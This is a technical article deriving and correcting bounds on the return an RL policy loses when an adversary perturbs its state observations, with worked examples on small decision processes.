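# Bounding the return lost to perturbed observations by how much a policy's actions change at each state

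## Perturbed observations, lost return and policy divergence

A self-driving car that navigates by GPS steers by a position reading that always contains some error. Suppose the car is in the middle of its lane, but the receiver places it two metres to the left. The controller steers right to correct this, and the car drives towards a wall on the right. The error changes only the steering, and the car's next position follows from its true position and that steering. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) introduces the problem with a similar example.

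In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns from rewards which actions to take. Since 2017, researchers have repeatedly shown that small, well-chosen errors in a trained agent's observations can ruin its performance. The 2020 paper proves that the return lost is at most the largest change in the agent's action probabilities over all states, times a factor that grows with the square of the planning horizon. Judging whether this bound is ever small enough to be useful requires precise definitions of the lost return, the change in the actions, and the most return any agent could lose.

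### Decision processes with false observations

The usual model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. At each step the process is in a state s (for the car, its position and speed) and the agent takes an action a (a steering angle). The process then moves to a next state s′ with probability p(s′|s, a), and the agent receives a numerical reward R(s, a, s′). A policy π gives the probability π(a|s) of each action in each state. A deterministic policy puts all the probability on one action in each state.

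A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less by multiplying the reward k steps ahead by γ^k, and the return is the sum of these weighted rewards. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away has a weight of about 0.37, and the weights of all steps add up to 1/(1−γ) = 100. This sum is the effective horizon. The value V(s) is the expected return from state s under the policy, and the action value Q(s, a) is the expected return when the agent takes action a in s and then follows the policy.

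Zhang and colleagues add an adversary to this model to get a state-adversarial Markov decision process, or SA-MDP. When the true state is s, the adversary shows the agent some state ŝ from a perturbation set B(s), usually all points within a distance ε of s. The agent draws its action from π(·|ŝ), while the reward and the next state still depend on s. In effect, the agent follows a perturbed policy, which acts in s as π would in ŝ. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) bases its attack method on this equivalence between perturbing observations and perturbing the policy.

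The adversary stands for the worst measurement error that the sensor's tolerance allows, whether or not anyone intends it. This distinguishes the SA-MDP from two older models. A partially observable MDP also has imperfect observations, but they follow fixed probabilities rather than being chosen as the worst case. In a robust MDP, the agent sees the true state and the uncertainty is in the transition probabilities, which suits a robot whose mass or friction differs from the simulator's.

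The optimal adversary for a policy chooses the false observations that minimize the policy's expected return from every state. Ṽ(s) is the policy's value at s under this adversary, so the value loss at s is V(s) − Ṽ(s). In *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) average this loss over the starting states and call the result the performance gap.

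False observations can remove all of a policy's return, as an example in the appendix of the 2020 paper shows. The example has three states and two actions, "stay" and "move on". Moving on leads from S1 to S2, from S2 to S3, and from S3 back to S1. The agent earns 1 for moving on from S1, 1 for staying in S2 and 1 for staying in S3, and 0 otherwise. The best policy moves on from S1 and stays in the other two states. It earns 1 at every step, so its value at γ = 0.99 is 100 in every state. Suppose an adversary can show the agent any state in place of the true one. It shows S2 when the agent is in S1, so the agent stays, and it shows S1 when the agent is in S2 or S3, so the agent moves on. The agent then earns nothing, and the policy's value falls to 0. A policy that chooses between the two actions with equal probability in every state has a value of 50, and the adversary cannot lower it because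 the policy acts the same way whatever it observes.

### The adversary's own decision problem

Finding the optimal adversary looks like a harder problem than finding a good policy. For a fixed policy it is the same kind of problem. The adversary sees the true state, chooses something (a false observation), and the process moves on with probabilities that depend only on the state and that choice. So the adversary has an MDP of its own. Its states are the original states, its actions are the false observations, and its reward is minus the agent's reward. Zhang and colleagues keep it inside B(s) by attaching a very large penalty to any other observation. Its best values satisfy

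Ṽ(s) = minimum over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a|ŝ) · Q̃(s, a),

where Q̃(s, a) is the expected reward for taking a in the true state s, plus γ times the expected Ṽ of the next state. The false state ŝ enters only through the policy.

Iteration solves the equation. It starts from any guess for Ṽ, computes the right-hand side for every state, replaces the guess with the results, and repeats. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so the values converge. In the three-state example, the procedure starts from zeros, finds a minimum of 0 in each state, and stops after one round. Against a fixed memoryless agent, the adversary's problem is equivalent to an ordinary MDP. Under mild conditions, an ordinary MDP has a best policy that is deterministic and memoryless, so the adversary gains nothing by randomising or remembering the past.

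The agent's problem is much harder. If the adversary is fixed, the agent faces a partially observable MDP, where memory can help. If the adversary can respond to each policy, there may be no memoryless policy that is best in every state, as in the three-state example. *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* (2026) studies agents that condition on past observations, which can get a higher return than any memoryless agent by detecting patterns in what the adversary shows them. The 2020 theorem concerns a fixed memoryless policy, so the difficulty of finding the best policy does not affect it.

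The size of the problem limits the procedure, because each round visits every pair of a true state and an allowed false one. A grid of 100 by 100 cells, with an adversary that can report the true cell or one of its four neighbours, has at most 50,000 such pairs, which is a small number. Humanoid, a simulated robot on which Zhang and colleagues test their methods, has a state of 376 numbers, and a table with only ten levels for each number would need 10³⁷⁶ rows. With images, the adversary also has too many choices. If it may raise or lower each pixel by one brightness level or leave it alone, an image of 1,000 pixels has up to 3¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁴⁷⁷, false versions. (These counts are derived here.) As Sun and colleagues point out, the adversary's state space and action space are both as large as the original state space.

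Researchers therefore train a neural network to play the adversary. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) takes this approach, and puts "optimal" in quotation marks because an approximate learner is not guaranteed to find the worst case. The learned adversary still finds much worse cases than earlier methods did. On two simulated robots, Ant and HalfCheetah, the strongest earlier attack stopped the robot and left it with less than a tenth of its normal reward, while the learned adversary made it run the wrong way and collect a large negative reward. The learned adversary does more damage because it plans ahead and can lead the agent step by step into a bad state, whereas a short-sighted attack only spoils the current action.

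That history is a reason to want a proof. If an attack lowers the policy's return by 60 points, the value loss is at least 60, but the next attack may lower it by 90. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026) also argue for a proof in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, because defences that had looked good in tests met new attacks designed against them, and a guarantee would end the cycle. The guarantee has to be an upper limit on the loss.

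### How far the actions move

A false observation does harm only by changing the policy's actions, so it is natural to measure the distance between π(·|s) and π(·|ŝ). The 2020 theorem uses the total-variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions' probabilities. Suppose the car's policy brakes with probability 90% and coasts with probability 10% at the true state, and the false observation changes these to 80% and 20%. The differences are 0.1 and 0.1, so the distance is 0.1. *The total variation distance between high-dimensional Gaussians* (2018) also halves the sum, which keeps the distance between 0, for identical distributions, and 1, for distributions with no overlap. The distance is also the lowest probability that the two actions differ when they are drawn jointly, which is 10% in this example.

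This distance is the policy divergence τ. The worst-state τ is its largest value over all states, with the adversary choosing the perturbation in each state.

For a deterministic policy τ is a blunt measure. It is 0 if the action stays the same and 1 if it changes at all, so a steering angle that moves by a hundredth of a degree counts as much as a full turn of the wheel. Zhang and colleagues avoid this for continuous actions by adding Gaussian noise to the action. Two Gaussians with equal spread σ and means a distance d apart have a total-variation distance of

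2Φ(d/2σ) − 1,

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. The reason is geometric. The two bell curves cross halfway between the means, and the distance is the probability that the first curve puts on its own side of the crossing, Φ(d/2σ), minus what the second puts there, 1 − Φ(d/2σ). For small d this is close to 0.4·d/σ. *Robustly Learning a Gaussian* (2017) gives the same slope, exactly 1/√(2π), for Gaussians of unit spread. Zhang and colleagues print twice that, about 0.8·d/σ, because their proof leaves out the half in the definition. Anyone who puts their figure into the theorem gets a bound that still holds but is twice as large as it should be.

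Suppose the car's steering noise has a standard deviation σ of 2 degrees and a false reading shifts the mean angle by d = 0.2 degrees. Then d/σ = 0.1 and τ is about 0.04.

Training methods mostly use a second measure, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is the average, under the first distribution, of the logarithm of the ratio of the first probability to the second. For the braking car it is 0.9·ln(0.9/0.8) + 0.1·ln(0.1/0.2), about 0.037. It is not symmetric (the other order gives 0.044), and it has no upper limit. It is convenient because the total-variation distance is awkward to compute for most distributions, whereas the KL divergence between two Gaussians with standard deviation σ and means d apart is d²/(2σ²), which a training algorithm can differentiate.

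Pinsker's inequality bounds the total variation τ by the square root of half the KL divergence. For the braking car, this bound is 0.135, while the true value is 0.1. For the Gaussians, it is d/(2σ), which is about a quarter above the true value when d is small. The next table, derived here from the formulas above, lists the three figures.

| d/σ | Exact total variation | 0.4·d/σ | Pinsker's limit |
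|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.050 |
| 0.5 | 0.197 | 0.199 | 0.250 |
| 1 | 0.383 | 0.399 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.683 | 0.798 | 1.000 |
| 4 | 0.954 | 1.596 | 2.000 |

Both shortcuts keep the bound valid, and neither loosens it much while the shift d is smaller than the noise's standard deviation σ. Once d reaches 2σ, the KL divergence is 2 and Pinsker's inequality limits the total variation distance only to 1, which is true of any two distributions.

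### The most a policy can lose

A bound on the value loss can also be vacuous, meaning that it is no tighter than the limit that holds for every policy. Let Rmax be the largest absolute reward in one step. The return is at most Rmax/(1−γ), from collecting Rmax at every step, and at least −Rmax/(1−γ), from collecting −Rmax at every step. No policy, under any adversary, can therefore lose more than 2·Rmax/(1−γ). At γ = 0.99 and Rmax = 1 this ceiling is 200, so a theorem that limits the loss to 400 is correct but adds no information.

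The ceiling can also be loose. In the three-state example, rewards run from 0 to 1 and returns from 0 to 100, so no policy can lose more than 100, which is half the ceiling. The optimal adversary causes exactly that loss. Subtracting 0.5 from every reward lowers Rmax to 0.5 and the ceiling to 100 without changing the value loss, because the policy's values with and without the adversary fall by the same amount. This adjustment, derived here, requires a process that never ends. If episodes can end early, a constant shift changes how episodes of different lengths compare. A bound below the ceiling may still be too weak to be useful. If a policy's value is 80 and the proven limit on its loss is 150, the bound guarantees a return of at least −70, which is only 30 above the −100 guaranteed without it.

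### Two kinds of certificate

Researchers use the word "certificate" for two guarantees, which *CROP* (2021), a framework for certifying policies, treats separately. A per-step certificate is a proof that no observation in B(s) changes the action at state s by more than a stated amount. A return certificate is a proven lower limit on the return of a whole episode under every allowed perturbation.

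Per-step certificates can be computed for neural networks. Zhang and colleagues use convex relaxation, which replaces each nonlinear unit with simpler upper and lower limits and so bounds the network's output over all inputs in B(s). If the agent picks the highest-scoring action, its choice is certified if no other action's score can exceed that of the action chosen at s anywhere in B(s). Continuous actions always change somewhat, and the method bounds how much.

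Return is harder to certify because one wrong action takes the car to a state it would not otherwise have visited, and certificates for the states along the original route do not cover that state. If n steps of an episode lack a certificate and the adversary can force any of m actions at each, finding the worst return by brute force requires running mⁿ trajectories (the 2020 paper prints nᵐ, evidently a mistake). With two actions, that is more than a million runs for 20 such steps and about 10¹⁵ for 50.

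Certificates also differ in how they limit the adversary. The SA-MDP allows a perturbation of up to ε at every step, whereas Li and colleagues limit the total perturbation over the whole episode. Measured in Euclidean distance, perturbations of size ε at each of 100 steps have a combined size of 10ε, so a return certificate for a combined size of ε covers only ε/10 per step (derived here). The two meanings of ε are easy to confuse when comparing published figures.

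An engineer would want a return certificate for the car, but a per-step certificate is easier to derive from the network. If a per-step certificate proves that no false observation moves the action distribution by more than τ in any state, how much return can the policy still guarantee, and is that better than the bound of −Rmax/(1−γ), which holds without any certificate?

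## The 2020 theorem: statement, proof and constant

Theorem 5 of Zhang and colleagues gives the missing link between the two kinds of certificate. If no allowed false observation moves the policy's action distribution by more than τ in any state, then in every state s

V(s) − Ṽ(s) ≤ α·τ, with α = 2·[1 + γ/(1−γ)²]·Rmax.

Here τ is the worst-state policy divergence, and the left-hand side is the value loss.

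Two numbers describe the process, γ and Rmax, and one describes the policy. The number of states, the shape of the road and the size of the neural network do not appear, so an engineer who has a per-step certificate for the car only needs to multiply. At γ = 0.99 and Rmax = 1, the multiplier α is 19,802. For the steering policy of the previous section, with τ of about 0.04, the limit on the value loss is 792, which is vacuous because the ceiling is 200. To get a limit below the ceiling, τ must be below about 0.0101, which means that a false reading may shift the steering by at most 0.05 degrees instead of 0.2. (These figures are derived here.)

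### Two policies in one process

Since the optimal adversary needs neither memory nor randomness, the perturbed policy π′ is an ordinary memoryless policy. The value loss is then the difference in return between two such policies in the same MDP, and bounds on that difference already existed.

They came from work on training, where an algorithm repeatedly replaces the current policy with a slightly different one and its designers want a guarantee that the new policy is not much worse. Sham Kakade and John Langford gave such a bound in 2002 for new policies that mix the old one with another in a fixed proportion. Matteo Pirotta and colleagues (2013) and Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, removed the restriction to mixtures. The 2015 version replaces the mixing proportion with the largest total-variation distance between the two policies at any state.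 *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) replaced this maximum with an average over the states that the old policy visits.

The training bounds limit the error in an estimate of the new policy's return, rather than the value loss itself. The estimate uses the advantage of each action, Q(s, a) − V(s), averaged over the old policy's states. In the 2015 theorem the error is at most 4γA·τ²/(1−γ)², where A is the largest absolute advantage, and the square makes it small for small updates. But the estimate itself changes in proportion to τ. A certificate against an adversary has to cover that change as well as the error, so Theorem 5 grows with τ rather than with τ².

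Achiam and colleagues state their theorem for an arbitrary function f of the state, which would normally approximate the value function. Zhang and colleagues set f to zero. This leaves only raw rewards, so the bound requires no knowledge of the policy's values. For a start in state s₀ the theorem then becomes

V(s₀) − Ṽ(s₀) ≤ [1/(1−γ)]·Σₛ d(s) Σₐ [π(a|s) − π′(a|s)]·r(s, a) + [2γ/(1−γ)²]·M·Σₛ d(s)·τ(s).

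The weight d(s), the visited-state distribution, is the discounted share of time that the unperturbed policy spends in state s. The expected reward for action a in s is r(s, a), and τ(s) is the total-variation distance between the two policies' actions in s. M is the largest absolute value that the perturbed policy's expected one-step reward takes in any state.

Both terms follow from the identity that a policy's return is 1/(1−γ) times its average one-step reward over the states it visits. Two policies can therefore differ in return because they earn different rewards in the same states (the first term) or because they visit different states (the second term).

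The first term comes from the change in rewards. In state s, the absolute differences between the two policies' action probabilities sum to 2τ(s), by the definition of total variation. Each unit of difference changes the expected reward by at most Rmax, so the expected reward in s changes by at most 2·Rmax·τ(s). Replacing every τ(s) with τ, its largest value over all states, and multiplying by the effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), bounds this term by 2·Rmax·τ/(1−γ).

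The second term bounds the return lost when the car ends up in different states. After a visit to s, the two policies' next-state distributions differ in at most a fraction τ(s) of their probability, and that fraction can stay displaced for the rest of the horizon. Summing these displacements over time shows that the total absolute difference between the two visited-state distributions is at most 2γ/(1−γ) times the average of τ(s). The factor γ appears because both policies start in the same state, so displacement can begin only one step later. Multiplying by M, which is at most Rmax, and by the factor 1/(1−γ) that converts average reward into return gives a bound of 2γ·Rmax·τ/(1−γ)².

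At γ = 0.99 and Rmax = 1, the first term is 200τ and the second is 19,800τ. So 99% of the bound comes from the possibility that the car reaches different states, and the rest from the immediate reward it loses.

### The missing factor

The two terms add up to 20,000τ, whereas the theorem has 19,802τ. The difference is a slip. Where Zhang and colleagues copy the 2017 inequality into their proof, they leave out the factor 1/(1−γ) in front of the first term. They then bound that term by 2·Rmax·τ, and this is the 1 in the bracket of α. With the factor restored, the bracket is

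1/(1−γ) + γ/(1−γ)² = 1/(1−γ)²,

so the corrected constant is α = 2·Rmax/(1−γ)², which is also simpler.

A process with a single state shows the error. The state never changes, so if the perturbed policy earns 2τ less at each step, it loses 2τ/(1−γ) in total discounted return. The first term has to cover all of that loss, but the printed version includes only one step of it. The next table, derived here, compares the two constants for Rmax = 1.

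| γ | Printed α | Corrected α | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 | 8 | 25% |
| 0.9 | 182 | 200 | 9% |
| 0.99 | 19,802 | 20,000 | 1% |
| 0.999 | 1,998,002 | 2,000,000 | 0.1% |

Strictly speaking, the theorem as printed is false. Consider a process in which one wrong action turns every reward from +1 to −1 for good, which the next section works through. At γ = 0.5 and τ = 0.1 its value loss is 0.73, while the printed bound allows 0.6 and the corrected one 0.8. At the discount factors that people use in practice the slip hardly matters. At γ = 0.99 the printed bound can fail only when τ is below about 0.0001, and it is then at most 1% too low. (Both results are derived here.)

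There seems to be no published correction, and the bracketed factor 1 + γ/(1−γ)² reappears in later work. *Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations* (Nie, Ji and colleagues, 2024) gives a version of the theorem that uses KL divergence instead of total variation. Pinsker's inequality changes the leading 2 to √2, but the bracketed factor stays the same.

Other researchers reached the correct constant without using the 2017 theorem. *Robust Visual Domain Randomization for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) compares a policy's returns in two processes that differ only in how each state looks to the agent, which is close to the problem of false observations. If the actions differ by at most τ at each step, the joint state-action distributions at step t differ by at most (t+1)·τ in total variation. The sum of γ^t·(t+1) over all steps is 1/(1−γ)², so the difference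 in return is at most 2·Rmax·τ/(1−γ)².

Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Adversarial Policies*, study an attacker who controls another agent in the same environment, but only with probability ε at each step. For rewards between 0 and 1, they bound the victim's loss by 2ε/(1−γ)², and note that this may not be tight when γ is close to 1. Subtracting 0.5 from every reward, as in the previous section, halves the bound to ε/(1−γ)² (derived here).

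### Running both policies until they part

A second proof gives the corrected constant directly and shows why it contains the horizon twice. It uses the property of total variation from the previous section, that the two policies' actions can be drawn jointly so that they differ with probability τ(s). This joint draw is called a coupling, and Schulman and colleagues also use one in one of the two proofs of their bound.

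Imagine two copies of the car that start in the same place. The first sees its true position, and the second sees whatever the adversary shows it. They draw their steering angles jointly, and every chance event on the road, such as a gust of wind, affects both alike. As long as the two cars choose the same action, they earn the same reward and arrive in the same state. Let T be the step at which their actions first differ. Before T the second car has lost nothing. From T onwards it can lose at most the ceiling, 2·Rmax/(1−γ), and the discount multiplies this by γ^T because the loss starts T steps into the future. Therefore

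V(s₀) − Ṽ(s₀) ≤ [2·Rmax/(1−γ)] × (expected value of γ^T).

It remains to find how early the cars are likely to part. The probability that they part at step t is at most the average of τ(s) over the states where the first car may be at that step. Adding these probabilities over all steps, with weights γ^t, gives at most 1/(1−γ) times the average of τ(s) over the visited-state distribution. The result is

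V(s₀) − Ṽ(s₀) ≤ [2·Rmax/(1−γ)²] · Σₛ d(s)·τ(s).

One factor of 1/(1−γ) counts the steps at which the policy can make a mistake, and the other counts the steps over which that mistake can reduce the return. At γ = 0.99 and τ = 0.001, there are 100 effective steps with a 0.001 chance of a mistake at each, so the expected number of mistakes is 0.1. Each mistake can reduce the return by up to 200, so the bound is 20.

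This form is stronger than Theorem 5 because an average of τ(s) replaces the maximum. Suppose τ(s) is 0.04 in sharp bends, where the car spends 2% of its discounted time, and 0 elsewhere. The worst-state bound is 800, four times the ceiling. The average of τ(s) is 0.0008, which gives a bound of 16 (derived here).

The bound can average over the states that the *unperturbed* policy visits, even though an adversary can drive the car into unfamiliar places where its steering is far more sensitive. The car reaches those places only after the two copies have diverged, and by then the bound already includes the maximum possible loss.

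The 2017 inequality contains the average, which Zhang and colleagues replace with the maximum in the last steps of their proof. The maximum's one advantage is that it holds for every starting state at once. The average depends on where the car starts, and on a large problem an engineer can only estimate it by running the unperturbed policy and certifying τ(s) at the states it visits. The resulting limit on the loss holds with some statistical confidence, and the sample may miss a rare state with a large τ(s).

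### The curved bound

The sum in the coupling proof counts too much. It includes the chance that the cars part at step 50 even for runs in which they parted at step 3. When τ(s) is at most τ in every state, the cars are still together after t steps with probability at least (1−τ)^t. The earliest parting that this permits is a constant chance τ at each step, and then the expected value of γ^T is the sum of γ^t·(1−τ)^t·τ over all steps, which is τ/(1−γ+γτ). So

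V(s) − Ṽ(s) ≤ ceiling × τ/(1−γ+γτ).

For small τ, this bound nearly equals the linear bound 2·Rmax·τ/(1−γ)². For large τ it flattens, reaching the ceiling only at τ = 1.

In *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, Lobel and Parr (2024) derive a curve of this kind for a different problem: bounding the error in a policy's predicted value when the agent's model of the world is slightly wrong. The traditional bound, the simulation lemma, adds a new error at every step. They point out that the total misplaced probability soon exceeds 1, which is impossible. They instead track the overlap between the true and predicted state distributions. If the model misplaces at most a fraction τ of the probability at each step, the overlap after t steps is at least (1−τ)^t.

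Their result applies to perturbed observations because the perturbed policy in the true world produces the same states and rewards as the original policy in a slightly inaccurate version of that world. For rewards between 0 and 1, the expected one-step reward is off by at most τ, and the absolute errors in the next-state probabilities add up to at most 2τ. Putting these into their formula gives τ/[(1−γ)(1−γ+γτ)], the curved bound for that range of rewards (the substitution is derived here). They also construct a pair of two-state processes whose values differ by exactly the bound, so no formula in the same quantities can give a tighter bound for their problem.

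In their example the model error acts like a heavier discount, and the same holds here. The policy keeps its original behaviour as if the discount factor were γ(1−τ), which shortens the effective horizon from 100 steps to about 50 at γ = 0.99 and τ = 0.01. The table, derived here for γ = 0.99 and Rmax = 1, compares the two bounds, with a ceiling of 200.

| Worst-state τ | Straight-line bound | Curved bound |
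|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 2 | 1.98 |
| 0.001 | 20 | 18.2 |
| 0.01 | 200 | 100.5 |
| 0.04 | 800 | 161.3 |
| 0.1 | 2,000 | 183.5 |
| 1 | 20,000 | 200 |

The straight line reaches the ceiling at τ = 1−γ, where the curve is at about half the ceiling. The 2019 step-by-step proof includes the fact that no total-variation distance exceeds 1, but then drops this limit to get a simpler formula. Keeping the limit would have given a bound between the line and the curve, about 127 at τ = 0.01 (derived here).

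The curve never exceeds the ceiling. For the steering policy with τ = 0.04, it gives a bound of 161, while the straight line gives 800, which is meaningless because it is above the ceiling. A bound of 161 is still a weak guarantee. To guarantee a loss of at most 20, a tenth of the ceiling, τ must be at most 0.001 with the straight line and 0.0011 with the curve. The two forms are nearly equal when the bound is small enough to be useful.

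The curved bound also holds only with a limit on τ(s) that applies at every step, so the average of τ(s) can't be used in it. Suppose that the false observation always changes the action in the starting state and never does so anywhere else, and that the car never returns to the start. The starting state has a weight of 1−γ = 0.01 in the visited-state distribution, so the average of τ(s) is 0.01. The averaged straight-line bound is 200, which is correct because the first action may ruin everything that follows. Putting 0.01 into the curved formula would give 100.5, which is too low for such a process (derived here).

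### The three-state example

The three-state example of the previous section, where the agent earns 1 for moving on from S1 and for staying in S2 or S3, shows how these bounds behave on a real loss. (The paper's printed list of transitions out of S2 and S3 does not fit this description, but its rewards and values do.)

With the adversary, the return of the policy that is best without one falls from 100 to 0. This policy is deterministic and the adversary changes its action every time, so τ is 1. Theorem 5 as printed limits the loss to 19,802, and the corrected version to 20,000, although the policy could lose at most 100. The curved bound gives 200. Subtracting 0.5 from every reward again halves the ceiling and lowers the curved bound to 100, which equals the actual loss.

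The coin-flipping policy has τ = 0, so each bound correctly gives a loss of 0. Zhang and colleagues describe this as an extreme case of their theorem. A τ of 0 guarantees only that the adversary cannot lower the policy's return. Always staying and always moving on also have τ = 0. Always staying has a value of 100 in S2 and S3 but 0 in S1, and always moving on has a value of about 33 in every state.

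The paper does not work out the policies between the best policy and the coin flip. Suppose the agent chooses the rewarded action with probability p ≥ 0.5 in every state. Without an adversary it earns p per step on average, so its value is 100p. The worst false observation swaps its two probabilities, so the value becomes 100(1−p). The divergence τ and the average reward lost per step are both 2p−1. The following table is derived here and uses the shifted rewards in both bounds.

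| p | τ | Value without adversary | Value under optimal adversary | Loss | Straight-line bound | Curved bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.505 | 0.01 | 50.5 | 49.5 | 1 | 100 | 50.3 |
| 0.55 | 0.1 | 55 | 45 | 10 | 1,000 | 91.7 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 75 | 25 | 50 | 5,000 | 99.0 |
| 1 | 1 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 10,000 | 100 |

Raising p increases the agent's value without the adversary and reduces its value with the adversary by the same amount. A training method that pushes τ towards 0 would move this agent towards the coin flip and reduce its normal return by up to half.

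The loss is exactly 100τ in every row, which is τ times one effective horizon. The straight-line bound is 100 times larger because it includes the horizon a second time, to allow for a mistake reducing rewards at later steps. In this process a mistake does not reduce later rewards, because the agent can earn 1 at the next step by choosing correctly, whichever state it lands in. The bounds depend only on γ, Rmax and τ, so they are the same for this process as for one in which a single wrong action ruins everything after it.

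## Two small decision problems: lasting and repairable mistakes

Even with the shifted rewards, the straight-line bound is a hundred times the three-state agent's actual loss. Either the bound is loose in general or this example happens to lose little. A process whose loss comes close to the bound would settle the question, and two states are enough to build one.

### A mistake that lasts

Suppose the car is either on the road or in a ditch. On the road, the right action gives a reward of +1 and keeps the car there, and the wrong action gives −1 and puts it in the ditch. Once in the ditch, the car stays there and receives −1 at every step, whatever it does. The largest absolute reward, Rmax, is 1.

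The policy always takes the right action on the road, but in the ditch it takes the wrong one with probability τ. Actions in the ditch have no effect, so these mistakes don't lower the return, and training on reward would never remove them. Suppose an adversary can show the car either state in place of the true one. Whenever the car is on the road, the adversary shows it the ditch, and the policy takes the wrong action with probability τ. The worst-state divergence is exactly τ.

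Let L be the value loss on the road. With probability τ the perturbed policy errs at the current step. From then on it collects −1 forever where the unperturbed policy collects +1 forever, so the error costs 2/(1−γ), which is the whole ceiling. With probability 1−τ both policies earn +1, and the car faces the same loss again one step later. So

L = τ·2/(1−γ) + (1−τ)·γ·L,

and therefore

L = 2τ / [(1−γ)(1−γ+γτ)].

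This loss equals the curved bound from the previous section, so no bound that uses only γ, Rmax and τ and holds for every process can be smaller. The table (derived here, like the other calculations for the two problems) gives the loss for three discount factors, with the straight-line bound 2τ/(1−γ)² in brackets.

| γ | Ceiling | τ = 0.001 | τ = 0.01 | τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 20 | 0.198 (0.2) | 1.83 (2) | 10.5 (20) |
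| 0.99 | 200 | 18.2 (20) | 100.5 (200) | 183.5 (2,000) |
| 0.999 | 2,000 | 1,000.5 (2,000) | 1,820 (20,000) | 1,982 (200,000) |

At γ = 0.99 and τ = 0.01, the car's value falls from 100 to −0.5, a loss of about 100 out of a possible 200. The car still steers correctly 99 times out of 100, but it has to be right every time to stay on the road. The chance that it is still on the road after 100 steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

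In the first column, going from γ = 0.9 to γ = 0.99 makes the effective horizon ten times longer and the loss 92 times larger, close to the 100 times expected if the loss grows with the square of the horizon. As τ shrinks, the loss approaches the straight-line bound, so a tighter proof could not remove the squared horizon from that bound.

### Where the printed constant fails

The printed version of Theorem 5 fails on this process. For small τ the loss approaches 2τ/(1−γ)², so any bound of the form "constant times τ" needs a constant of at least 2/(1−γ)². Zhang and colleagues print a smaller constant. At γ = 0.5 and τ = 0.01 the car loses 0.079, but the printed bound is 0.060. At γ = 0.9 and τ = 0.01 it loses 1.83, and the bound is 1.82.

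The printed bound is too low in this process whenever τ is below (1−γ)²/(1−γ+γ²). That threshold is one third at γ = 0.5 and about 0.011 at γ = 0.9. At γ = 0.99 and τ = 0.00001, the loss is 0.1998, while the printed bound is 0.1980. The gap is small, but anyone who reports a certificate should use the corrected constant, since it takes no extra work.

### A mistake that costs one step

The second problem differs only in that the wrong action on the road, which still gives a reward of −1, leaves the car on the road. The adversary can still show the policy the ditch, though the car never ends up there. The policy, the adversary, γ, Rmax and τ are unchanged.

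The policy now loses an average of 2τ in reward at each step, and no mistake affects later steps. The lost return is therefore 2τ/(1−γ), with one factor of 1/(1−γ) instead of two.

| γ | τ = 0.001 | τ = 0.01 | τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.2 | 2 |
| 0.99 | 0.2 | 2 | 20 |
| 0.999 | 2 | 20 | 200 |

At γ = 0.99 and τ = 0.01 the loss is 2, compared with 100.5 in the first problem. The straight-line bound is still 200 and the curved bound is still 100.5.

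Most real mistakes lie in between. Suppose a wrong action makes the car collect −1 for ten steps, starting with the step of the mistake, before it is back on the road. One mistake then lowers the return from that step by 2·(1 + γ + … + γ⁹), which is 19.1 at γ = 0.99. With a 0.01 chance of a mistake at each step and 100 effective steps, the expected number of mistakes is 1, so to first order the loss is about 19. The exact loss is 17.6 because the car can't make a new mistake while it is recovering from the last one.

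### The performance-difference identity

An exact formula explains the gap between these processes. It goes back to Kakade and Langford's work of 2002, and it expresses the value loss through the action values Q(s, a) of the unperturbed policy:

V(s₀) − Ṽ(s₀) = [1/(1−γ)] · Σₛ d̃(s) Σₐ [π(a|s) − π′(a|s)] · Q(s, a).

Here π′ is the perturbed policy and d̃(s) is the discounted share of time that the *perturbed* policy spends in state s. To prove the identity, split the loss V(s) − Ṽ(s) in any state s into two parts. The first is Σₐ [π(a|s) − π′(a|s)]·Q(s, a), the loss from choosing worse actions now and following π afterwards. The second is the loss from continuing under the adversary, which is γ times the expected loss at the next state that the perturbed policy reaches. That loss splits in the same way, and adding up the first parts along the trajectory gives the identity. Achiam and colleagues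 write it with advantages instead of action values, which is equivalent because each policy's probabilities sum to 1, so V(s) cancels.

The inner sum has a simple limit. The adversary can move at most a share τ(s) of the probability from one set of actions to another, and the worst it can do is to move all of it from the best action to the worst. So the inner sum is at most τ(s) times the action-value range at s, the difference between the best and the worst action value there. *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (2026) proves this kind of inequality by subtracting the midpoint of the function first, so that only its spread counts and not its size. With the largest range over all states, the loss is at most

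τ · (largest action-value range) / (1−γ).

The action-value range can't exceed 2·Rmax/(1−γ). Substituting this maximum gives back the straight-line bound, so the second horizon factor in that bound comes from assuming the largest possible action-value range.

On the road in the first problem, with γ = 0.99, the right action is worth 100 and the wrong one −100, so the range is 200. In the second problem the right action is still worth 100, but the wrong one is worth −1 + 0.99·100 = 98, so the range is 2. The next table compares different numbers of steps lost to a mistake, with γ = 0.99 and τ = 0.01.

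| Steps lost per mistake | Action-value range on the road | Share of time on the road under the adversary | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 100% | 2 |
| 10 | 19.1 | 92% | 17.6 |
| 100 | 126.8 | 62% | 78.1 |
| All later steps | 200 | 50% | 100.5 |

With these values of γ and τ, the loss is the range times the share of time on the road. The third column also shows why the curved bound bends. Once a car is in the ditch, the adversary can't reduce its return any further, so the adversary gains less from later opportunities.

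The identity also agrees with the direct calculation in the three-state example, where the action-value range is 1 in every state and both give a loss of 100τ.

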